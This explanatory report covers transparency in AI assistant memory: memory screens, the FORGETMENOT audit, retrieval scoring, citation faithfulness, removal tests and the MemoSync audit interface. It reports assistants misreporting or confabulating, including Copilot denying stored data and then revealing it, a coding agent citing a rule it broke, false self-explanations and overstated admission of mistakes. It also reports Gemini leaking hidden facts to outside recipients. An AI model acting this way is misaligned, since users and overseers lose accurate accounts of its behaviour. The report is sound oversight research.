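Users are more likely to read a summary, but this kind of error is harder to find in one. It might include the sentence "Ana often travels to events at the host's expense", which sounds true and contains neither "trip" nor "hotel". Ana could accept the whole summary while M-12 remained in the store. A summary works better as the top layer of a display, where users can open each sentence to see the items behind it and each item to see the original message.

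Editable files are already familiar to many developers. Those in the MemoSync interviews wanted to keep their existing CLAUDE.md files, and seven had tried separate memory tools and found them hard to fit into their work. A file also shows the text that the model may receive, without another program shortening it. But it doesn't show how that text is used, and it becomes harder to follow as it grows. In a later trial of the tool, Zhang and colleagues suspected that participants who shared a text file with the agent had lost track of its contents.

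A board also shows the scope of each memory. All 12 developers distinguished between personal, project and session memory, eight of them in those terms. MemoSync therefore shows three columns, one for each scope. A developer can drag an item from "session" to "project", open it to read a fuller description, or view its history. Retired items move to an archive, from which the developer can restore them. The board has a synchronised text version, so developers can edit whichever they prefer.

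A board would show Ana an error that the other forms could easily hide. M-12 should apply only to her March trip. If the software had filed it under everything she does, the assistant might refuse her hotel claims for the rest of the year, even after someone corrected the March decision. On a board, she could see the card in the wrong column. The display depends on correct labels, though, and a language model usually proposes them.

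None of these forms draws attention to the most important information. In the 2024 interviews, nobody had noticed private information in ChatGPT's plain list of memories on their own. Zhang and colleagues responded with MemoAnalyzer, a browser add-on that estimates which private facts someone could infer from a user's past messages and stored memories. It marks the most sensitive facts in red and less sensitive ones in blue, with stronger colours for more confident inferences. Clicking a fact shows the messages that support it, with the relevant words highlighted.

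In a five-day comparison with 36 people, participants preferred the add-on MemoAnalyzer to ChatGPT's ordinary settings and to manual editing. However, MemoAnalyzer makes its own inferences, which may differ from any that ChatGPT has made and stored. It is therefore better at warning people about what their messages reveal than at showing them what the company has stored.

### The screens people had in 2026

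In the summer of 2026, ChatGPT's memory screen moved from a list towards a summary, while Claude's changed from a summary to a list of topics.

As of late October 2026, OpenAI's help article directs users to Settings, then Personalization, then Memory. Depending on their account, they see either the newer summary or the older list of saved memories. The list may offer search, sorting and version history. When it announced the new system, OpenAI described the summary as a way to see the "highlights" and suggested chatting with the model to learn more about a particular area.

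According to the help article, the summary may omit a detail because it is less relevant, is unsuitable for the summary, or comes from a source that ChatGPT does not display individually. The article does not explain what makes a detail unsuitable, so a user cannot tell whether the summary would include, for example, a note about an illness, which they might most want to check. To look for remembered information elsewhere, the user has to go through saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

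After Anthropic extended memory to free accounts in March 2026, Syracuse University told its staff and students how to view Claude's older memory summary. Anthropic replaced that summary on 25 August. Its *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the replacement as a list of short files under the heading Topics, each of which users can open, edit or delete.

Anthropic tells users, in the 31 August version of its help page, that the Topics list contains everything Claude remembers. This is a stronger promise than OpenAI makes, and outsiders can test it. But the list doesn't cover the whole memory store. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, which may contain facts that never became topics, and each project has a separate memory. Claude may therefore have access to a record of a user's trip even if nothing about it appears under Topics.

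*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot gave users less to look at when the researchers used them in June and July 2026. Google's documentation described a control for managing memories, but the option was missing from the researchers' Gemini accounts, so they could delete only their recorded activity. Copilot had a "manage memories" screen in its personalization settings. It showed none of the facts the researchers had mentioned in ordinary chats, but it did show some after they pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this".

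A company could make any of these screens less misleading by adding a line that states what the list includes and leaves out. For example, a screen might read "This page lists 41 saved notes. The assistant can also search 212 past chats, which are not listed here." Users still wouldn't see what is in the chats, but they would know that the list is incomplete.

### How planted facts test a display

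An ordinary user cannot tell whether a memory screen is complete, because the missing items are not on it. An outside tester can check by opening a new account and mentioning some unusual facts, chosen in advance, in conversation. If the assistant later repeats one of them and the memory screen does not show it, the screen is incomplete.

The facts a tester plants, which security researchers call *canaries*, must be hard to guess. Suppose a tester mentions that a trip's host was the Quillmere Institute, a name invented for the test. If the assistant later gives that name in a new chat, it almost certainly came from the account's data. An assistant that says the traveller likes coffee might just have guessed.

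Testers can measure how unusual a phrase is by its *perplexity*, which depends on the probability that a language model gives each word or word fragment after reading the earlier ones:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of words or fragments and pᵢ is the probability of each. If a model gives every part of a phrase a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. A higher perplexity means the phrase is harder to predict. Jarin and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to check that their planted values were less predictable than common alternatives.

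The check works better for some facts than for others. A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the system stored it. Gender, country and marital status, which were all on the list of planted facts, have few likely values however carefully a tester combines them, so a correct answer may be a lucky guess. A tester can estimate the number of lucky guesses by asking the same questions in a new account that has never received the facts.

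A single recovered fact that is missing from the screen proves that the display is incomplete, but failing to recover one is only weak evidence that the display is complete, since the assistant may withhold a fact it has stored. In one of the audit's examples, Copilot denied having the user's date of birth when asked directly, then gave it in response to a more manipulative prompt.

### The FORGETMENOT audit

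Jarin and colleagues audited five assistants (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika) by planting facts about two invented people. Each persona had about 83 personal attributes in 11 categories, including health, finances, family and life events. The personas had unusual combinations of age, illness and experience, and their identity and card numbers belonged to nobody.

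A language model wrote realistic conversations in which the personas revealed these facts while asking for help with emails, budgets and other everyday tasks. Some messages contained typos and unfinished sentences. In the ordinary conversations, the personas never asked the assistant to remember anything. In a second version, the persona pasted in a document or email containing both the facts and phrases such as "remember this", then asked for help with the text. Jarin and colleagues used this version to test whether an assistant would mistake words in the document for a request from the user.

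The researchers used software to operate the assistants through their ordinary websites, because the APIs lacked the consumer memory feature. Using free accounts, they collected about 3,800 sessions over about 400 hours in June and July 2026. They left out Meta AI and Perplexity, which dropped their memory features during the study, and Grok, whose defences against automated use prevented reliable testing.

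The researchers deleted the chat history and left the long-term memory on to compare the screens with what the assistants retained. They saved the contents of any memory screen, asked general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and then asked about each attribute separately. GPT-4.1 compared the replies with the planted facts. Its labels matched the human labels 99 per cent of the time on 500 replies that two people had also labelled.

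The table shows the results after ordinary conversations, as counts out of 83 attributes. Most counts are converted from published percentages, and Replika's total is calculated from the published average.

| Assistant | On the memory screen | From a general question | From specific questions | From any method | Share of known total on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 | 49% |
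| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 | 65% |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 | 81% |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 | 0% |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 | 0% |

The abstract of *FORGETMENOT* gives the gap between visible and stored information as "around 20%", which is a difference in percentage points. On average, specific questions recovered 21.2 percentage points more of the 83 attributes than the screens displayed, or about 18 extra attributes per assistant. The gap was 34.9 points for Copilot, 31.3 for ChatGPT, 30.1 for Gemini, 9.6 for Replika and zero for Claude. Across all five assistants, the screens showed 86 attributes, about half as many as the 174 that specific questions recovered, but the "20%" is easily misread as meaning that the screens omit only a fifth of what is stored.

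Claude's screen was incomplete even though the difference was zero. The screen and the specific questions each produced 21 attributes, but all the methods together produced 26, so the sets differed. Five attributes appeared only through questions. An auditor who compared only the totals would miss this.

When asked the general question, Claude listed only five attributes, although its screen showed 21. ChatGPT listed 26, fewer than half of those it disclosed when asked about each one. These omissions cast doubt on the developers' habit of asking an agent to repeat its memory, and on OpenAI's suggestion that people chat with the model to learn more. Specific questions work better, but users have to suspect that a fact is stored before they can ask about it.

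When the personas pasted in text containing memory phrases, the average gap rose to 25.5 points. Copilot's gap shrank to 18.1 because its screen displayed 33 attributes, while Gemini's grew to 42.2. Explicit requests seem to have made some information more visible in Copilot, but they did not reduce the gap across products.

An assistant can disclose items missing from its memory display to people outside the chat. In a separate test with both chat history and memory available, Gemini wrote emails to an outside recipient and disclosed the planted fact in 31.9 per cent of cases, although the current conversation had not mentioned it. Gemini's memory display was empty, so a person who checked only that display would have had no warning.

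### How far to trust the gap

The audit gives good evidence that people could not see everything the assistants could use. It is less clear where the hidden information was stored. Jarin and colleagues treat it as internal long-term memory, but some may have come from chats that the companies had not finished deleting. The audit's tests found traces in all five assistants after a full deletion.

The Gemini results make this explanation plausible. Gemini's memory control was unavailable, so the researchers followed the same steps to delete only the chats as to delete everything. Specific questions recovered planted facts in 10.3 per cent of replies in the chats-only condition and in none after the supposedly complete deletion, for which the researchers waited 48 hours. The delay may account for the difference. Whether the cause was slow deletion or a hidden store, information the user could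 not see was still available, but a company would need a different fix for each.

The products have also changed since the audit. The researchers cleared ChatGPT's memory with the older "saved memories" controls, and OpenAI was still extending the new summary from paying customers to free accounts that summer, so the ChatGPT row probably describes the older list. Claude's row probably describes its older summary, since Anthropic announced the list of topics only in late August.

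If so, an older summary showed a larger share of the known attributes than an older list did, the opposite of what their formats alone would suggest. But Claude also retained fewer attributes than ChatGPT, so its summary had less to leave out, and the two products differed in many other ways. The comparison therefore cannot show that summaries are better, but it does show that a list of exact items can be incomplete. The list may cover one store while the assistant draws on another.

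Tests with two personas on free accounts can reveal that items are missing from the screen, but not how much it omits for a typical paying customer. A company can get a better estimate for its own product by planting facts in test accounts and repeating the comparison whenever it changes the memory system. It should test each source separately, including past chats, files and connected apps, so that it can state on the screen which sources are covered.

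## Show which memories were used and whether they changed the answer

To understand why the assistant refused her hotel claim, Ana would need to know which of her notes the model received on 14 March and whether it would have refused the claim without them. A complete list of her notes would not show this. Developers have the same difficulty with coding agents. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 developers for MemoSync. Nine could see the memory store but not which items the agent had selected for a request, and 11 could not tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular item.

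### How software chooses an item

Retrieval software often gives each item a score and takes the highest. A much-copied formula comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues built a simulated village whose characters ran on a language model. The software ranked each character's memories like this:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

*Recency* starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the item. *Importance* is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model gives the item when the software stores it. The prompt offers brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. *Relevance* is the closeness of the item's embedding to that of the current situation, measured by cosine similarity. The software then rescales each of the three across all the items, so that the lowest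 value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The α terms are weights, and Park and colleagues set all of them to 1. The top-ranked items that fit go into the context.

Suppose Ana files her hotel claim again on 3 April, two weeks after she corrected M-12, and the software has room for one more item. It can choose the corrected M-12, which it last retrieved on 20 March, or M-20, a note about how she likes to receive refunds, which it retrieved two hours ago. Two weeks is 336 hours, so M-12's recency is 0.995 to the power of 336, or about 0.19. Assume that values in the store range from 0 to 1 for recency, 1 to 9 for importance, and 0.30 to 0.80 for relevance.

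| | M-12, version 2: "The host paid for Ana's flight only." | M-20: "Ana wants her refunds in one monthly payment." |
|---|---|---|
| Recency, raw and scaled | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Importance, raw and scaled | 5 → 0.50 | 3 → 0.25 |
| Relevance, raw and scaled | 0.80 → 1.00 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Score | 1.69 | 1.84 |

The system selects M-20 because it is recent, although it has nothing to do with who paid for the hotel. If the context already includes the faulty summary S-3, the assistant may well refuse Ana again, and she will think her correction wasn't saved.

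Other weights would reverse the result. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the formula for coding agents and weights recency at 0.5, importance at 2 and relevance at 3. With those weights and the same scaled values, M-12 scores higher, about 4.1 to 2.8. Neither set of weights is correct in general, but the choice between them decides whether the assistant sees Ana's correction.

The formula also favours items the software has already picked. Because recency is measured from the last retrieval, each time the software picks M-20 it improves M-20's chances for the next request, while an unused correction's chances keep falling.

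*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) asserts that most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme. This is hard to check for commercial products. OpenAI, for example, says only that ChatGPT decides which available information is relevant to a response.

### What to show about the selection

The finance officer who investigates Ana's second refusal needs more than the list of items that reached the model. A useful display might read:

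- **Selected:** M-20, score 1.84 (recency 0.99, importance 0.25, relevance 0.60)
- **Narrowly missed:** M-12, score 1.69 (recency 0.19, importance 0.50, relevance 1.00)
- **Left out before scoring:** two items outside this project's scope, one disputed item
- **Weights:** 1, 1, 1

The officer needs the second line to find the problem. Without it, they would see a harmless-looking note about refunds and have no reason to suspect that the system had just used it instead of a better one.

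The third line is necessary because filters run before the ranking. Software may exclude withdrawn items, items filed under another project, items from the wrong dates or, as in LEDGER, disputed items. An excluded item has no score, so it can't appear among the near misses however relevant it is. If the software had filed M-12 under the wrong project, only the filter line would reveal it.

The display should also show the raw values, because scaled scores are comparable only within one retrieval. If somebody adds an item with a relevance of 0.90, M-12's scaled relevance falls from 1.00 to 0.83, even though neither M-12 nor Ana's request has changed. An officer who compared Monday's score with Friday's could mistake the drop for a change in M-12.

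Ana probably doesn't want decimals, so the interface could show her a sentence such as "Chosen mainly because the assistant used it this morning". Ordinary code, not a model, should produce that sentence from the score.

### In the context, cited, or decisive

A score explains how an item got into the context, but not what happened next. For that, a log can show that the model received the item, the answer can cite it, or an experiment can show that the answer depends on it. An interface that labels all three "memories used" will mislead people, because a model can easily receive and cite an item that made no difference to its answer.

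ChatGPT's sources panel is the best-known display of this kind. According to OpenAI, it can list past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails that helped personalise an answer. Depending on the source, the user can open it, correct or delete it, or mark it as relevant or not relevant. The panel appears beside the answer, so users can act on a bad item as they read. However, if a user shares a link to the chat, the recipient won't see the sources.

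OpenAI warns that the panel may not show every factor, but its help article does not explain whether the panel lists everything the software retrieved, what the model reported using, or what a later check found to matter. A user should therefore treat an entry as a lead to follow up. A developer could remove this doubt by labeling each entry "given to the model", "cited by the model" or "changed the answer in a test".

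### What a citation proves

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation *faithful* if the cited document supports the statement and the model relied on that document to produce it. Evaluations have mostly tested the first condition. A model can meet it by producing the answer first and then citing a source that agrees, which researchers call *post-rationalisation*. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of how models generate citations internally, calls the link between citation and influence "a critical, unverified assumption".

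A small change to a passage can change which source a model cites. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a question and five passages, and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence in the model's answer into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the request again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added four words from that sentence to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the context.

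The citation moved to the planted words in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9 per cent on one based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, though their pooled counts give 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. These figures measure how easily someone can divert a citation, not how often citations are wrong in ordinary use. Still, a memory store contains a lot of repeated text. S-3 shares most of its wording with M-12, so a model that read both could cite either one, regardless of which it relied on.

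Training a model by rewarding correct answers may not solve this. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same model. None of the three cited more faithfully overall, and one did slightly worse. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, but it could have missed a smaller one.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for answers that came from a model's training even though the model cited a passage. They replaced a date or number throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, it had not taken that value from the passages. Six open models kept the original value in between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of testable claims. The four larger models attached citations to between 89 and 100 per cent of the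 claims that kept the original value, about as often as to claims that did come from the passages. However, the share of claims that kept the original value depended on the size of the change, and fell from 8.2 to 4.6 per cent on one model and from 13.3 to 8.5 per cent on another when dates were moved by two to five years instead of 18 to 40.

They also tested a common automatic check, a program that judges whether a passage supports a statement, and it separated the two kinds of claim no better than chance. For one model's 35 claims from training, the cited passages never contained the value in the answer, yet the program rated them as slightly more supportive than the passages behind the genuine citations. A tick from such a checker in a sources panel would be reassuring but give little evidence of where an answer came from.

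These experiments used small models and factual questions, so they don't give an error rate for ChatGPT's panel or for an assistant with personal notes. The problem also differs with personal notes, because no model learned in training who paid for Ana's hotel. But a model may have learned that hosts who pay for a trip usually cover the hotel, and it could refuse because of that assumption and then cite M-12.

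### The removal test

To run a removal test on M-12, the finance officer can compare the context saved with D-107 against a copy without that one line, leaving everything else alone, including the versions of the model and the policy. Language models usually pick words partly at random, so each version needs many runs. Suppose the results are these:

| Context | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
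| With M-12 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Without M-12 | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The refusal rate drops from 80 to 30 per cent, a difference of 50 percentage points. With only 20 runs of each version, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 23 to 77 points, so there is clearly an effect, but its size is uncertain. A single run of each version would have been much less reliable. At these rates, only 56 per cent of such pairs (0.8 × 0.7) would show a refusal with the memory and an approval without it.

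Ana wants to know whether M-12 caused her own refusal, D-107, and an average over 20 runs does not quite answer that. If M-12 never turns a refusal into an approval, then about six of the 16 refusals would have happened without it and M-12 caused the other ten, so the chance that it caused D-107 is 10/16, or about 63 per cent. That is enough to justify a fresh review of her claim. The assistant also refuses her nearly a third of the time without M-12, and the company should find out why.

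If the software runs retrieval again after deleting M-12, another item may take its place, and the comparison then mixes the effects of the deletion and the replacement. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by freezing the retrieved set before removing anything from it. Rerunning retrieval is the right way to test what would happen to future claims if Ana deleted the item.

Testers also need to know how often the answer changes when nothing else does. In one version of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence. All of the answers cited that passage before the planting and between 79 and 90 per cent did afterwards, so the high rate afterwards is not evidence that the planted words had a strong effect.

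Memory's effect on free-text answers is harder to measure than its effect on refusals, which can simply be counted. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses two models to judge it. The first is given answers produced with and without the memory, unlabelled and in random order, and picks the better one. The second is given the memory and decides whether the answer used it and whether the use helped, was unnecessary or created a risk. This keeps a chance improvement in wording from being counted as an effect of memory. ConMem runs the comparison on invented future requests before storing an item, which can catch errors such as recording that the user is vegetarian when it is a colleague who is. Its decisions matched users' own choices about what to store 75.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.2 per cent for storing everything. The judging therefore adds little accuracy so far, although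 it does keep out some bad items.

Removing the note shows whether it affected the answer. To learn whether the *error* in the note affected it, the officer can replace "trip" with "flight only" and run the request again. Abbas and colleagues prefer replacement because it makes the model choose between two values, while deletion only withdraws some support. In their first attempt, they changed the facts in the body of each passage but forgot the titles, so a passage about "2029" might still have the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this roughly halved the rates they had measured. In Ana's case, the equivalent mistake would be to correct M-12 and leave the old wording in S-3.

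Larger models may also detect the edit. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model in the study, with 14 billion parameters, gave both the false value from the passage and the true one, with a warning that the source looked wrong. Simply counting which value appears would misclassify those answers.

### When two items say the same thing

By 18 March the store held both M-12 and the newer summary S-3, and both said that the host had paid for the trip. Suppose Ana resubmits her claim that day, before anyone corrects either item, and the company later tests the result:

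| Items in the context | Refused |
|---|---|
| M-12 and S-3 | 16 of 20 |
| S-3 only | 16 of 20 |
| M-12 only | 16 of 20 |
| Neither | 6 of 20 |

Removing only M-12 or only S-3 changes nothing, because the other still carries the same mistake. An interface that tests one item at a time would therefore report to Ana that her notes had nothing to do with the refusal, even though together they caused the same 50-point increase as before.

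Yang and colleagues prove this for any two harmful memories that can stand in for each other: removing one of them always shows an effect of zero. They propose an average borrowed from game theory, the *Shapley value*. Imagine adding the items to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much each item changes the result when it arrives:

value of item *i* = average over all orders of [result with *i* and the items before it − result with only the items before it]

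If M-12 is added first, it raises the refusal rate from 30 to 80 per cent, and S-3 then adds nothing. If S-3 is added first, it produces the same rise and M-12 adds nothing. Each item therefore gets the average of 50 and 0, or 25 percentage points, and the two values add up to the full 50-point rise.

Testing ten context items one at a time takes 11 versions of the context, or 220 runs at 20 runs per version. Testing every combination takes 1,024 versions and 20,480 runs. MeClear instead uses a random sample of orders. It hides the most harmful items for that one request and checks that the answer improves, but doesn't change the memory store. Yang and colleagues report that MeClear found 85.9 per cent of the harmful items they had planted and restored the right result in 82.3 per cent of tasks, 25.5 percentage points more than removing items one at a time.

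The averages need clear labels too. Three copies of a wrong note would each be assigned a third of the effect, and could look minor in a ranked list. Items can also depend on each other. M-12 leads to a refusal only in combination with the policy clause about costs a host has covered, so removing either one might bring refusals down to six, and each would seem responsible for the whole effect. For Ana, a plain statement about the group is clearer: "The result changes if M-12 and S-3 are both removed, but not if only one of them is."

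A company can get that statement with only 40 runs if it has recorded provenance. S-3 lists M-12 as its parent, so the software can remove an item together with everything derived from it. This will miss duplicates with separate origins, such as notes from two different messages, but searching for similarly worded items should find most of them.

### Reading the model's picture of its user

An answer can also depend on something that no memory item states. The model might infer from Ana's phrasing that she is young or junior, and answer her differently. No memory screen would list the inference, because nobody stored it. Researchers can sometimes detect it with a *probe*, a small classifier that estimates one attribute from the model's internal numbers.

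*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows such estimates beside the chat. It covers the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent, and updates them during the conversation. A user can also "pin" a value, such as male for gender, which sets the system's confidence in it to 100 per cent. The chatbot then regenerates its response, and an alert marks the change.

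Pinning an inferred trait tests its effect on the answer, roughly as removing a note tests the note's effect. Ana could keep her claim the same, switch the pinned status from low to high, and see whether the assistant treats her better. She would need repeated runs here as well. The percentage beside each trait gives the confidence of the estimate, not the trait's effect on the answer, and a model can hold information about a user that makes no difference to a particular reply.

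The dashboard's four attributes are a small part of what a model might infer, and it cannot display a trait unless someone has built a readout for it. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a company using a model through a commercial service usually lacks. That company would depend on the model's developer to offer the display.

### MemoSync, from proposal to audit

Zhang and colleagues combined most of these pieces in MemoSync, an interface for coding agents. Besides the board of memory items, it gives the developer something to check before, during and after each *turn* (one request and all the work the agent does in response). The paper follows an invented developer, Ben, who is adding Stripe payments to an online shop that already accepts PayPal.

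Before the agent starts, Ben reviews proposed changes to the memory store, and nothing enters it until he approves. The first screen shows new items drawn from the conversation, such as "All amounts in this project settle in USD", each with a suggested scope. The second offers items from his other projects. MemoSync presents a borrowed rule in three forms: the original, a general principle without the old project's details, and a version rewritten for the new project. The third screen lists items that conflict, repeat each other or look out of date.

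Ben then sees the items MemoSync proposes to put in the context for this turn, each with a line about how the agent is expected to use it. For the rule about order totals, the agent is expected to compute the total from stored prices and ignore the figure sent by the customer's browser. Ben can remove items, add others from the store, or ask in plain language for a different selection. The button that starts the work shows how many items it will send. He therefore knows for certain which items are in the context before the agent can act on a bad one. However, the expected uses are a model's predictions, and the agent may do something else.

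As the agent works, it writes an item's identifier wherever it acts on that item. The interface turns the identifier into a link only if it matches a real item in the store, so the agent cannot cite a memory that doesn't exist. In the example, Ben reads that the agent is taking the order total from the browser's request, with a citation to the rule that forbids this. He presses Stop next to the citation, writes a correction, makes it compulsory for the rest of the run, and lets the agent continue. The citation did not prove that the agent had followed the rule, but it let Ben see the rule and the violation together on the screen and compare them.

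After the turn, an audit gives every item one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Shaped | The item changed what the agent did |
| Violated | The agent did not follow the item |
| Not applicable | Nothing in the turn called for the item |
| No visible effect | The audit found no sign of the item in the work |

A second mark shows whether a result comes from the agent's own citations ("self-reported") or from the audit's reading of the whole exchange ("audit-found"). When Ben later asks for a test charge of $12.50, the agent writes the amount as 12.5, although a stored rule requires whole cents (1250). The agent never cited the rule, so only the audit catches the violation. Ben can jump to the line in question and make the rule compulsory for the next turn. If the agent keeps violating an item, MemoSync proposes rewording it.

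Memolet, an earlier design that Yen and Zhao presented in 2024, left more of the selection to users. It turned pieces of past conversations into objects on the screen, and users chose which ones the model should reuse and how. Choosing by hand makes it clear that the user decided to include an item, but it takes effort and works only for things the user remembers discussing. Ana would not have picked the note that corrected M-12 unless she had already guessed that the assistant needed it. MemoSync's proposals reduce this problem, but people may approve whatever the model suggests. Zhang and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend that such systems also show which items the agent did not select and why.

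### How independent is the audit?

Zhang and colleagues wanted the audit to judge the work separately from the agent's own account, since an agent may claim to follow a rule while breaking it. MemoSync only partly achieves this. When the turn ends, the software copies the conversation into a separate branch, where the coding agent's model reviews it. The reviewer can disagree with the agent's citations, as it does over the 12.5. But if the model misunderstood "whole cents" the first time, it may do so again during the review. The reviewer is also exposed to any misleading text that the agent read.

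The four labels are not equally trustworthy. Anyone can confirm "violated" by comparing the rule with the line of code. "Shaped" implies that the result would have been different without the item, but the audit never runs the task without it. If a stored preference asks for short function names and the agent writes short names, it might have done so anyway, and the transcript can't show whether it would have. "Consistent with this item" would be a more accurate label until someone has done a removal test. "No visible effect" is already suitably cautious.

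People may rely on the labels more than they should. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who depended on automated aids tended to miss problems the aids didn't flag. In their trial, developers using MemoSync did judge more accurately which items the agent had applied, but the trial tested the whole system, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the audit.

A company could make the audit more independent without replacing it. It could give the transcript and the items to a model from another developer, which would at least have different weaknesses. Ordinary code can enforce rules like the one about whole cents without a model. For a sample of turns, the software could run removal tests on the items labelled "shaped" and publish how many passed. The company could also plant violations in test projects and count how many the audit finds. If the audit caught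 45 of 50 planted violations and raised two false alarms in 50 clean turns, the interface could show both figures beside every label, so Ben would know how much he still had to check himself.

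## Let users ask about past decisions

When Ana asks in April why the assistant refused her hotel claim, the software can let the model answer from its April context, or it can look up decision record D-107, answer from its entries, and tell her where the record has gaps. Both answers may read equally well, so Ana can't tell from the wording which kind she got.

### Two answers to Ana's question

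Without D-107, the April context might contain only Ana's question, the expenses policy and S-3, the travel summary that still repeats the mistake about the host. The model might then write:

| Claim in the bad answer | Mark | Check against the records |
|---|---|---|
| "I refused your 420-euro hotel claim on 14 March." | Recorded | D-107 agrees, though the model took this from Ana's question |
| "Your travel summary shows that the host paid for the trip." | Unsupported | The software wrote S-3 on 16 March, two days after the refusal |
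| "I compared your claim with the host's invoice." | Unsupported | D-107 lists no such invoice |
| "I considered a partial payment." | Unsupported | D-107 lists no alternatives |
| "I would have approved it with an itemised receipt." | Unsupported | Nobody has tested this |

The comparison with the invoice never happened, but this answer still sounds plausible. Finance departments do compare invoices and ask for receipts, and a model that has learned from many such cases can easily produce the usual reasons for a refusal.

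With D-107, the answer could be:

| Claim in the good answer | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant refused your 420-euro hotel claim on 14 March at 11:20." | Recorded | D-107, request, time and action |
| "It had retrieved one note: 'The host paid for Ana's trip.'" | Recorded | D-107, items retrieved |
| "It applied clause 4, which rules out costs a host has covered." | Recorded | D-107, rule applied |
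| "It probably took 'trip' to include the hotel." | Inferred | The note, the clause and the model's stated reason |
| "You corrected the note on 20 March, after the refusal." | Recorded | M-12, version 2 |
| "The record lists no other outcomes that it considered." | Recorded | D-107, alternatives |

Ordinary code can write the recorded lines by copying fields, so the model needs to write only the inferred one. Having a model mark the claims afterwards is riskier. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used a model to judge whether coding agents' logs supported claims that simple matching rules could not settle. In a sample of 99 such claims, the model accepted 66, but only 36 passed a check by hand, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

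### How accurate are free explanations?

A model asked about an earlier choice can give a definite answer even if it never made one. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which a model saw ten numbered options and an instruction to "secretly choose" one. The text was identical in every run and contained no choice. When the model was later asked what it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten options. When the researchers instead wrote a secret choice into the context, the model assigned about 99.9 per cent probability to that option. A user who asked only once in the first version would have seen a single number and could easily have mistaken it for a memory.

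Having the true cause in the conversation does not guarantee an accurate explanation either. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an expected entry, such as Einstein, that appeared more than 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers edited the model's written reasoning to include a reason for omitting that entry, it appeared only 7 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the reason.

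They then asked each model why it had left the entry out. Some of the inserted reasons were mild, such as a complaint that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The three models gave the mild reason in 14, 35 and 71 per cent of replies. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, they gave it in only 1, 5 and 18 per cent. In many of the other replies, the models gave unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover diverse fields.

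The mild reasons are closer to Ana's case, because a model may avoid repeating hateful text whatever caused its answer. The rates may also be too low, because Hao and colleagues say they asked the question only when the entry was missing, but they count follow-ups for all 30,000 altered runs, including those where the model had kept the entry. If all the accurate replies came from runs where it was missing, the rate for DeepSeek-R1, one of the three models, would rise from 35 to 63 per cent for mild reasons, but only from 5 to 7 per cent for extreme ones.

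Other evidence suggests that explanations contain useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, and the best models' explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained two models to make choices using hidden weights, for example by giving more weight to one feature of a product than another. The models' reports of their weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50, so the reports accounted for 25 to 30 per cent of the variation. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. A model's explanation is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about D-107, but it isn't reliable enough to settle why Ana lost 420 euros.

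Models can also be wrong about their own habits. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically handled their own mistakes. The models chose "explicit admission" in 96.4 per cent of responses, but their observed rate of explicit admission averaged 22.9 per cent. If Ana asks whether the assistant usually checks who paid for a hotel, the software should count the checks in past decision records.

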